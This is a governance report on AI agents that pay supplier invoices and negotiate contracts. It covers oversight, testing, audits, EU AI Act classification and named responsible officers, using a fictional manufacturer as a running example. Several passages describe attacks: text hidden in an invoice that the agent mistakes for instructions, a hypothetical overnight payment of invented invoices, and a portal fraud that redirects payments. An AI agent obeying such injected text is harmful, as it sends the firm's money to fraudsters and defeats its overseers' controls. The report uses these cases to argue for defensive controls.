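# Governing AI agents that move money or negotiate contracts: human oversight, testing, audits and certification

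## What AI agents do, and what the four safeguards are

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal someone has given it, using outside tools such as a payment system or an email account. Companies now use agents to pay suppliers' invoices, place orders and negotiate contracts, often without an employee reviewing the individual payments or clauses. The four main safeguards are human oversight while the agent works, testing before it starts, periodic audits once it is in use, and a formal assessment against stated requirements, which may lead to a certificate.

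### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Other software turns some of that text into commands to outside systems, called tool calls.

Suppose an accounts employee asks an agent to pay this week's invoices. The agent plans to open the inbox, read each invoice, compare it with the purchase order, and pay it. Its first tool call is a request to the email system, which might return a PDF from a supplier. The agent uses that result to choose its next step, such as looking up the order. If the quantities agree, it calls the payment system. If they don't, it may write to the supplier or pass the invoice to a person. This loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. Older invoice software follows a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent works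 out the sequence as it goes.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five properties that distinguish agents: they plan, call outside tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things outside themselves, and adjust the plan to the results. They consider tool use the critical difference from a language model on its own. For a finance department, the ability to change things outside the system matters most. If a chatbot recommends paying the wrong supplier, a clerk still has to act on the advice and may notice the mistake, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake has already sent the money. In a negotiation, the error may already be an offer that the other side has accepted.

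The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns in the June 2026 consultation draft of its guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or repair what an agent has done. But a firm can also choose to limit an agent to giving advice. The same draft describes a large international bank whose agent watches for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to block them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, but the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect.

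Long chains of steps are another problem, because an agent can take hundreds of them and, as the FSB draft notes, go wrong at any one. GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* includes an illustration from the research firm Gartner, cited by Ian Phoenix of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which three agents that are each right 80% of the time form a chain that is right only 52% of the time (strictly, 51.2%). The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step catches an earlier one, so it probably understates the accuracy of a well-built system. It does show why a system can score high on each step and still produce mediocre results overall.

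### A fictional manufacturer

A hypothetical manufacturer buys an agent from a software company and gives it two jobs. The agent pays 4,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging €2,500 each. This comes to €10 million a month, or about 200 invoices and €500,000 every working day. It also renegotiates 200 supply contracts a year, averaging €150,000 each, for a total of €30 million a year.

If each invoice takes six steps and the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time (an invented and generous figure), it handles 99.4% of invoices without a mistake. The remaining 0.6% comes to about 24 invoices a month, worth some €60,000. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, such as a wrong cost code, but some would not.

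Systematic errors are arguably a bigger worry than random ones, because an agent with a flaw tends to repeat it. If nobody notices a fault in the payment routine for a working week, it affects invoices worth €2.5 million. A needless 2% concession on an average contract of €150,000 costs €3,000, which is more than the average invoice. If the agent makes the same concession every time, the manufacturer loses €600,000 in a year. The cost of a bad clause is harder to estimate, but an agent that gives away the right to cancel may have exposed the firm to the full €150,000.

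### How many financial firms use agents

The best figures on adoption come from finance, where surveys are frequent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It found that 52% were actively adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The adoption rate was 57% among fintechs, the younger technology-led companies, and 45% among traditional institutions.

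The 52% figure may be too high for the industry as a whole. Firms chose whether to take part and rated their own progress, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance itself warns that keen adopters may have been more likely to respond. Small firms are also heavily represented, with 37% of the sample having around 50 employees or fewer. But the answers are now close to a year old, and adoption has probably grown since.

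IT-Online's *Financial services leans into AI* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 800 industry professionals by the chip maker Nvidia. In it, 42% said their companies were using or assessing agents, and 21% said they had already deployed them. Nvidia sells the hardware, so it has an interest in a high number, but its 21% is close to Cambridge's 23%, which provides a rough cross-check. Banks in the Asia-Pacific region seem more hesitant. Deccan Herald's *AI agents in banking* describes a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which nearly half of those banks were running pilots or using agents in only a few functions, and about 23% used none. Only 23% governed their agents through a formal system that covered each agent's whole life and its access rights. Accenture sells advice on governing agents, but the finding is plausible.

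None of these percentages measures how many firms let an agent commit money by itself, but a newer figure comes closer. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech in Frankfurt that 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most firms have AI but few have given it the authority to transact, and that gap matters more for this subject than the 52% does. Asset management differs from accounts payable, though, and a company may well let AI handle its invoices long before its trades.

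The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It strengthened the draft's recommendations on AI agents, citing financial firms' growing interest in them as one reason, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

### The four safeguards

Human oversight means that people can follow what the agent does and can prevent or stop an action. A person may approve each action before it happens (human-in-the-loop) or watch the agent and step in when needed (human-on-the-loop). Either way, the person judges whether a particular payment or contract clause should go ahead. However, the FSB draft lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among common misconceptions about AI.

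In pre-deployment testing, the firm runs the agent on realistic cases, and on cases designed to make it fail, before it can handle real money. This shows how the agent behaves under the conditions that the testers thought to try.

A periodic audit is a later examination of records and behaviour to check whether the agent, and the people around it, still meet the requirements that applied at the start. They may no longer do so, because software, suppliers and staff habits all change.

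The remaining safeguard has two parts. Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets stated requirements before anyone puts it on the market or into use. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a system or an organisation meets a named standard. A certificate for a company's management procedures differs from one for a product. Both parts help people outside the firm, such as customers, insurers and banks, know what they can rely on without having watched the agent themselves.

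The FSB draft adds that the people who test or audit a system should be independent of the team that developed it and skilled enough to challenge it.

None of these safeguards can replace the others, however well it is done. The example of the fictional manufacturer shows why. Suppose the software company holds a certificate for the January version of the agent. In February the manufacturer tests the agent on old invoices, some with forged bank details, and the agent stops every forgery because the account number doesn't match the supplier's record. The manufacturer also sets an approval trigger, a condition that halts the agent until a person agrees. Any payment above €10,000 needs a signature.

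In May an IT employee connects the agent to a web portal where suppliers upload invoices and update their own details. A fraudster breaks into one supplier's account on the portal and changes the bank details in the supplier's profile and on three waiting invoices. The agent copies the new bank details into the manufacturer's records, finds that the invoices match the records, and pays. If the three invoices are for the average amount, the manufacturer loses €7,500.

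Nobody had done anything obviously wrong beforehand. The certificate and the February test were sound, but they covered an agent without access to the portal. The FSB's final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain access to new tools. Each payment was far below €10,000, so none required approval. Even a clerk who checked every payment would have compared the invoices with a record that the agent had already overwritten. A June audit with access to the signed contracts would find the false account number, but only some weeks after the money left.

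A trigger that fires on any change of bank details, whatever the amount, would have helped, and is probably the cheapest improvement available. The manufacturer would still need a test to check that the trigger works, and an audit to check that staff read the requests before approving them. Its bank or insurer would have only the manufacturer's assurance that any of this was in place, unless somebody independent had checked.

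### Who supplies the agent and who uses it

Responsibility for these safeguards falls on both the provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. In the example, the software company is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own accounts department is both.

A third company often makes the language model that the agent runs on. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of the financial firms ran internal workflows on models from outside. Nannini and colleagues stress that EU law treats the model and the agent as separate objects in such cases, with separate duties for the provider of each.

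Because of this division, a provider can test its product in general but doesn't know the manufacturer's suppliers, its payment limits or who is on duty at a given time. The manufacturer knows all of that but usually can't look inside the model. In the portal fraud, the deployer made the change that defeated the safeguards, and the provider may never have heard of it.

Opinions differ on who should be responsible when something goes wrong. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators put the primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution. Among financial firms 18% agreed, as did 16% of AI vendors, but both groups more often preferred to decide case by case. According to GFTN, Phoenix said the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is not writing a new rulebook for agents because its existing regime already makes the board and senior management accountable, however much autonomy they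 give an agent.

### Law, guidance and standards

The texts that set out what a company must do differ widely in legal force, and binding law is the smallest part of them. The central law in Europe is the EU AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into risk classes. Among permitted uses, those classed as high-risk carry the most demanding duties. The Act does not define "agent", but it still covers agents because, as Nannini and colleagues show, they meet every element of its definition of an AI system. Older laws also apply. For example, an agent that reads invoices with people's names on them is processing personal data, so the EU's data protection rules cover it like any other software.

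Guidance from financial authorities has a different status. The FSB states that its activities are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. Its draft presents the sound practices as options firms can choose from, and notes that following them doesn't release a firm from local law. A bank that ignores the guidance breaks no rule by doing so, but it may well have to explain why to its supervisor. The manufacturer isn't a financial institution, so the guidance isn't addressed to it, but it should probably still use the ideas for an agent that pays out €10 million a month.

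Standards bodies publish voluntary standards, which companies adopt by choice or because a customer requires it by contract. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that manage AI systems. In the Cambridge survey, 27% of regulators referred to the ISO/IEC standards on AI, compared with 42% for the EU AI Act and 41% for guidance from financial standard-setters.

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that companies can choose to follow. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026 the seven main standards for the AI Act were still drafts, according to Nannini and colleagues, so a software company that advertised its agent as "AI Act compliant" that spring could not have been relying on any of them. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish them in the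 last quarter of the year.

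## Deciding whether an agent is high-risk

A company that wants to use an agent needs to distinguish two meanings of "high-risk". In the EU AI Act, the term refers to a legal class of uses that carries special duties. More broadly, it describes any agent whose errors could cause serious or irreversible harm. An agent can be high-risk in only one of these senses, so the manufacturer in the example has to run two tests, both of which start from a list of what the agent does.

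### The action inventory

Nannini and colleagues call making this list the provider's foundational compliance task. It should cover all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. They put it ahead of studying the technology because most agents share the same basic design, while the laws that apply depend on the agent's domain, its actions and whose rights those actions affect. Their advice is for providers, but the manufacturer should keep an inventory too, since only the manufacturer knows which systems its staff have connected.

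| | Paying invoices | Negotiating contracts |
|---|---|---|
| External actions | Reads email, looks up orders, writes to suppliers, changes supplier records, pays | Drafts and sends offers, accepts terms |
| Data flows | Invoices and bank details come in, payment orders go out | Old contracts and counteroffers come in, new offers go out |
| Connected systems | Email, accounting software, bank, supplier portal (since May) | Email, contract archive, signature service |
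| Affected persons | Suppliers and their staff, sole traders in particular | The same, plus any freelancers who live off the contract |

The most important entry here is "changes supplier records". That ability made the portal fraud possible, and nobody had considered whether the agent needed it. An inventory from January is out of date as soon as the agent gets a new tool. If the IT employee had been required to update the inventory before connecting the portal, somebody might have asked whether the agent needed to change supplier records.

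Nannini and colleagues suggest arranging the entries in four levels, from domain to business process, type of decision and individual action. For example, a €2,500 payment to one supplier would be an action under the decision type "releasing payments", within the process "paying suppliers" and the domain "finance". Each action inherits the risk labels of the levels above it unless someone sets an exception, so the firm doesn't have to assess 4,000 payments a month one at a time. A spreadsheet is probably enough for one agent with two jobs.

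The inventory also brings up laws beyond data protection. For example, an agent that gives investment advice comes under the EU's rules for investment firms.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

A system can legally count as high-risk in two ways. One is by being a safety component of a product regulated for safety, such as a lift, or by being such a product itself. An accounts agent clearly falls outside this category, especially since a 2026 amendment confirmed that systems used solely for automation, convenience or efficiency have no safety function.

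The other way an agent can be high-risk is through Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Only specific uses within those areas count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, although the Commission can add to it under certain conditions. The list does not include paying a company's bills or buying its supplies.

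Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The amount of money at stake makes no difference. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve the agent's actions. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

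Among the listed high-risk uses, the closest to moving money is assessing the creditworthiness of a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. If the manufacturer also asked its agent to decide which customers may pay after 60 days, the agent would not be high-risk as long as it assessed only companies. Self-employed customers are harder to classify because the law treats them as natural persons. In the Commission's example, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not high-risk if it uses only business data. An agent that looked into a self-employed plumber's household finances might well be high-risk.

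A system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is exempt from the credit category, so a check for forged documents doesn't make an agent high-risk under the Act. A system that only sets the price of a loan also falls outside that category, but one that scores the borrower and sets the price in a single process is covered.

All of this is the Commission's reading, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. It also predicted that even the non-binding draft would influence how national authorities read the law.

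### Border cases

An agent that negotiates supply terms can be high-risk if the other side is a worker. Annex III covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work-related relationships. The European Commission interprets "terms" as the elements without which one side might not have agreed, such as pay, working time and leave. In its view, a decision counts even if a manager formally takes it, provided the manager relies heavily on the system's output. The Commission also includes relationships with self-employed people who work alone and whose position resembles an employee's. So an agent that negotiates employees' pay is high-risk under the Act, and one that negotiates the day rate of a freelance engineer who works mostly for the manufacturer probably is too.

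By contrast, an agent that compares bids doesn't count as high-risk just because a sole trader might submit one, as long as it judges the proposal and not the person. Ranking freelancers by response time and past ratings is judging the person. A few freelancers among the manufacturer's 200 contracts could therefore affect whether the agent is high-risk more than all the other contracts, which are worth about €30 million.

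The boundary is clearer for insurance. The high-risk class includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and the Commission extends this to changes in exclusions, deductibles and other policy terms. Using an agent to negotiate a health policy with an applicant is therefore high-risk, while using it only to price the applicant's car or home insurance is not.

Providers of general office agents are the most likely to fall into the high-risk class unintentionally. According to the European Commission, if the sales material and contracts present a system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. A single exclusion in the terms of service won't help if the provider's own examples promote recruitment. Nannini and colleagues say the provider can either block uses such as employment,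 credit and healthcare, through both contracts and technical controls, or build the product to meet the strictest rules it can foresee. Blocking those uses is easy for a company that sells an invoice agent, but the maker of a general agent would lose part of its market.

A deployer can also make an agent high-risk by changing how it is used. If the manufacturer's personnel department starts using the supply agent to negotiate working hours, a use the provider never intended, the manufacturer may legally become the provider and take on a provider's duties.

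Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk class either. If one agent collects freelancers' ratings, another proposes a day rate and a third sends the contract, the Commission would assess them as one system.

Systems that fall within a listed use are exempt if they have little influence on the outcome. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has finished, the detection of departures from past decisions, and preparation for an assessment. For example, an exempt system could convert CVs into a standard format but not score them. Systems that profile people are never exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like people's reliability or performance at work. An agent that signs or pays on its own will rarely qualify, because in all four cases the real decision is meant to happen elsewhere. Providers apply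 the exemption themselves, but they must still register the system in an EU database, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published by then.

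According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards arrive, so companies shouldn't plan on a further delay. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Launching early can therefore keep an agent outside these rules, but perhaps not for long, because providers revise their agents often.

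Some transparency duties apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, people must be able to know when they are dealing with an AI system, including an agent that emails a supplier's sales manager about delivery terms.

The European Commission's AI Act help desk page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act covers agents but calls the Commission's regulatory considerations on them "only preliminary". A company that classifies an agent now should record its reasons and the date, because it may have to revisit the classification.

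### A test by consequence

For the manufacturer, neither job is high-risk under the Act unless some of the contracts are with freelancers. This legal classification indicates almost nothing about how much damage the agent could do.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, offers a more useful set of questions in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5. The framework is guidance, not law. It treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and how easily someone could reverse its actions. IMDA gives entering into a contract as an example of a hard-to-reverse action, because other obligations follow from it.

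The likelihood of harm rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, and reliance on an outside supplier whose product the firm can't inspect. It also rises with exposure to outside material, which makes prompt injection possible. For example, the agent may mistake text hidden in an invoice for instructions. IMDA treats speed separately, as a factor that worsens the other risks because people can't step in before the harm occurs. Its list has no separate entry for the sum at stake or the number of people affected, and the assessment of an agent that handles money should include both.

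| Factor | Paying invoices | Negotiating contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Value | €2,500 on average, €500,000 a day | €150,000 on average, about €125,000 a day |
| Reversibility | Poor once the money reaches a fraudster | Poor once the other side has accepted |
| Autonomy | Modest, since the routine is much the same each time | High, since the agent chooses what to concede |
| Speed | About 200 payments a day | Less than one contract a day |
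| Untrusted text | Every invoice | Every counteroffer |
| People affected | Suppliers waiting for their money | Suppliers, possibly freelancers |

Adding these factors into a single score would hide the combinations that matter. The worst is when an agent reads untrusted text and can take actions that are hard to reverse, because an outsider can then trigger an action that nobody can undo.

Rating individual actions rather than the whole agent also helps. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells an agent platform, did this for its own IT help desk. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, with a sample audited every two weeks. An engineer must approve the fix for another 30%. The agent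 doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the sorting worked.

The method needs some adjustment for payments. Dayos lets its agent act on its own only when an action is fully reversible, and a completed payment rarely is. Under that rule, the manufacturer could let its agent assign cost codes. Changing a supplier's bank details should be off limits to the agent, or at least require approval. Routine payments to a known account fall between these two cases, and the argument for automating them is that each one is small.

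### How much could leave before anyone notices

Small payments add up, so the manufacturer should also estimate how long an error could go unnoticed. If someone compares the bank statement with the orders every evening, an error lasts about one working day. With a weekly check, it lasts about five. If nobody checks, the first warning may be a supplier asking to be paid, perhaps after 20 working days. The table applies these three assumed delays to the manufacturer's normal volumes.

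| Unnoticed for | All payments wrong | One payment in 20 wrong | Random mistakes (0.6%) | Value of contracts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | €500,000 | €25,000 | €3,000 | €125,000 |
| 5 working days | €2.5 million | €125,000 | €15,000 | €625,000 |
| 20 working days | €10 million | €500,000 | €60,000 | €2.5 million |

Losing the full €10 million is unrealistic, since hundreds of unpaid suppliers would complain well before the month was over. A fraud that diverts one payment in 20 is more worrying because it could plausibly last the whole month. The last column shows commitments, not losses. If the agent conceded 2% more than it needed to on each contract, the loss over 20 days would be €50,000.

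Cutting the delay from 20 days to one reduces every figure by 95% without making the agent more accurate. To get the same reduction by improving accuracy, the provider would have to eliminate 19 of every 20 errors, which for most firms would surely cost more than a daily check.

However, the table assumes that payments go out at their usual pace. The agent makes 200 a day because that is how many invoices the suppliers send, but it could make far more. If a hidden instruction got the agent to pay invented invoices overnight, it could empty an account holding €3 million before the evening check, unless a spending limit outside the agent stopped it.

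The manufacturer should decide beforehand how large a loss it could absorb. If that limit is €100,000, a weekly check is too slow even for the one-in-20 fraud. A daily check would keep the loss from that fraud to €25,000, but a fault that affected every payment would still exceed the limit before the check. On these numbers, the payment job is clearly high-risk in the wider sense. The negotiation job is too, since a single bad contract could exceed the limit.

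### Should the law follow the domain or the action?

Under the Act's test, an agent that scores people applying for phone contracts is high-risk, but one that pays out €10 million a month is not. Whether this makes sense depends on the law's purpose.

The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that loses money through its own agent chose to use it, and can set limits, buy insurance or sue the supplier. Someone whose mortgage application was marked down by a system did not choose that system and may never learn why it marked them down. The domain is also often a better guide to harm than the action. For example, an email rejecting a job applicant is more serious than one confirming a meeting. A closed list lets most companies establish quickly that they are outside it, whereas a rule for every agent that spends money would cover even those that book train tickets.

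The case for regulating agents by their actions starts with the fact that some of those actions can't be undone. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that the Act's oversight rules assume people can halt or reverse what a system does. Once an agent has placed an order or executed a transaction, there may be no "safe state" to return to. They recommend better standards and guidance rather than a new way of classifying systems. But the oversight rules they criticise apply only to high-risk systems, so the manufacturer's agent doesn't have to meet them. An agent's actions can also change after the provider has fixed its intended purpose, as they did when the manufacturer connected the portal.

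Lawmakers can tie duties to an action, as a recent proposal does. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the regulation, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 and which is not yet law. One article would cover software that concludes contracts for consumers, largely regardless of what they are buying. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a set price) or none. If the agent's provider received a payment for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen.

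Much of the disagreement depends on who bears the loss. When a manufacturer's agent pays the wrong account, the firm that chose to use it bears most of the harm. The domain test seems a reasonable basis for public duties in that case, though it is a poor guide to the controls the firm needs to protect itself. The argument for duties based on actions is much stronger when an agent moves other people's money, as a bank's agent might with its customers' savings, but the proposed article on consumer contracts doesn't cover financial services.

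## Naming the responsible officer and giving the role real power

In the portal fraud, the IT employee who connected the agent to the supplier portal didn't need anyone's permission. The accounts department used the agent, IT maintained it and the software company had sold it, but nobody at the manufacturer had the job of deciding which systems it could access. After the loss, the manufacturer made its finance director the responsible officer, the named senior person who answers for the agent and has the power to restrict or stop it.

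### Duties, powers and competence

The finance director takes on five duties. Each comes with a power, because she can't reasonably answer for an agent that other people can change, or keep running against her will.

| Duty | Power it requires | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the register of agents | Block any agent, tool or connection that isn't on it | Provider, version, tools and the date of each change |
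| Approve the mandate | Lower any limit on her own authority | Every signed version |
| Sign the release decision | Refuse release, even if the firm has already paid for the agent | Test results and her reasons |
| Receive audit findings | See all logs, including any the provider holds | Each finding, with a deadline for fixing it |
| Report incidents | Stop the agent and go directly to the board | Times, decisions and who made them |

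The register lists every agent the firm uses, along with its action inventory. The mandate sets out in writing what an agent may do, for whom, up to what value and until when, and technical controls enforce it. For example, a mandate might let an agent pay invoices from approved suppliers until the end of the year, up to €10,000 per payment without a signature. The release decision lets the agent start handling real money, or start again after a change.

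The responsible officer, a deputy who covers her holidays, and the clerks who review payments should all be able to use the kill switch, which halts or restricts the agent at once. Only the officer or her deputy should be able to restart the agent, because restarting it means deciding that the problem is over.

The board still decides how much the firm can afford to lose, which in this example is €100,000. If the managing director wants to release the agent against the responsible officer's advice, the board should make that decision itself and record it in the minutes. The directors, rather than the officer, then answer for the release.

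The responsible officer needs to understand how the firm pays its suppliers, which systems the agent can change, and why text in an invoice might mislead the agent, but she doesn't need to know how to train a language model. She should be able to read the agent's logs and notice when a test has left out something important, such as a supplier whose bank details have just changed. For everything else, she needs enough time and a budget for outside experts.

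The DPO Centre, a compliance services company, lists similar tasks for what it calls an AI officer, including mapping and classifying systems, reviewing suppliers and reporting risks to senior leadership. Its list doesn't include the power to stop a system, which is probably the most important power to have over an agent that makes payments.

### How close the law comes

No general law yet creates this role, though the EU AI Act requires part of it. Under Article 26(2), the deployer of a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Once this duty applies, a deployer could meet it by appointing a capable shift supervisor, without making any senior person answer for the system as a whole. Zunic Law, a law firm, strongly recommends that every organisation name an AI officer, though it says the law doesn't require one.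 In the United States, the Biden administration told every federal agency to designate a chief AI officer, as BTW Media reported, but that policy covers only the government.

The closest match is Regulation 10 of the data protection rules in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own commercial laws. The regulation covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. A firm that uses such a system commercially for high-risk processing must appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer. "High-risk" here is a concept from data protection law, not the AI Act's class. According to the technology company Noqta (2026), the regulation came into force in September 2023, with full enforcement from January 2026.

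Summaries of the rule differ on whether a firm must have the officer. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) presents the officer as one of several alternative conditions. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* says a firm needs both the officer and a certificate for the system, and Noqta agrees. A firm in the DIFC should plan for both the officer and the certificate. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* explains that amendments proposed in 2026 would give the officer roughly the authority of a data protection officer and require expertise in governing and certifying systems.

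Even this office exists to protect people's data, so an agent could empty its owner's bank account without doing any high-risk processing as the DIFC defines it.

### What older offices can contribute

Other binding laws have created the five offices in the table, which have some of the right features. None of these laws requires a manufacturer to name a person responsible for its payment agent.

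| Office | What to borrow | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager (UK financial law) | A written statement of what one person answers for | Covers financial firms only |
| Money-laundering reporting officer (UK) | The officer personally decides whether to report | Concerns suspected crime, not errors |
| Data protection officer (EU's GDPR) | Independence and access to top management | Advises and monitors but doesn't decide |
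| Person responsible for regulatory compliance (EU medical-device law) | A check before each product's release | Works for the maker, not the user |
| Assigned overseer (AI Act, Article 26(2)) | Training and support as well as authority | Covers only legally high-risk systems |

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the most useful model for liability. Each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, and many lost access to their accounts.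 The PRA found that Abarca hadn't ensured that the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. An officer who accepts a software company's word that an agent is safe could be making a similar mistake.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases that, to take reasonable steps with AI, senior managers should consider the use case carefully, understand what the tool depends on, examine how their company tested and approved it, and monitor its performance. It also thinks the manager of a business area could not escape responsibility by saying that the heads of IT and risk were responsible.

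A money-laundering reporting officer receives suspicions from staff and decides whether to pass them to the National Crime Agency. Failing to report can be a crime. The manufacturer's officer should likewise be able to report a problem without the consent of the department that caused it, though the manufacturer doesn't need criminal penalties.

The data protection officer's role is harder to copy. The GDPR forbids the employer to tell this officer how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. It also bars the officer from other work that creates a conflict of interest, such as deciding how the firm uses personal data. The finance director decides what the agent may do and may also want the savings expected from it, so she can't oversee it independently. A sensible solution is to let her decide and have an internal auditor check her work. The auditor would get the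 protection from dismissal, and both would have access to the board.

Under medical-device law, a manufacturer can divide the compliance role among several people if it states in writing which areas each person is responsible for.

### What financial regulators now expect

Regulators in Singapore and the UK have mostly chosen to extend the duties of existing managers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. The guidelines set out supervisors' expectations and are not law. According to Digital Policy Alert, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents.

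The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that boards and senior managers must set clear accountabilities, but can use existing structures instead of creating a special AI committee. Institutions remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them. If an institution can't reduce an outside service's risks to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that the inventory of AI systems should include their approved uses, their training data and the people accountable for them. A basic policy is enough for low-stakes uses such as proofreading emails.

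The guidelines take effect in two phases. Institutions need their oversight arrangements, inventory and risk assessments in place by 7 October 2027. A year later, they also need the full set of testing, monitoring and human controls, with the staff to run them. During that year, the people a bank has named as accountable for an agent could still lack some of what they need to control it. MAS plans to consult on further guidance for agents in 2027.

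The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee concluded that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on accountability and on how much assurance senior managers should obtain. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the committee's description of the Bank of England's approach as "wait and see". Both regulators had told the committee that they saw no need for a new senior manager role for AI. The FCA-commissioned Mills Review also left the senior managers regime unchanged in July, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026).

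The FCA published its examples of good practice and areas for improvement on 19 October 2026. There are 20 brief case studies, which create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for AI risks in their areas from the design stage. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says these managers don't have to be technical experts but must understand AI well enough to oversee and challenge its use. Compliance, risk and audit staff need the authority to intervene. The FCA also encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

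The FCA's criticism of firms that added governance late would also apply to the manufacturer. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that staff at those firms had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged, and that later fixes left gaps in accountability. But the examples come without new requirements, so they don't settle the committee's question of how much assurance is enough. A senior manager still has to judge that, and may learn the answer only from an enforcement case.

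Reporting duties are likely to grow. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. A bank's officer may therefore have to report even a payment that someone stopped just in time.

### The scapegoat objection

Naming an officer could just give the firm someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). As a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

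In 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

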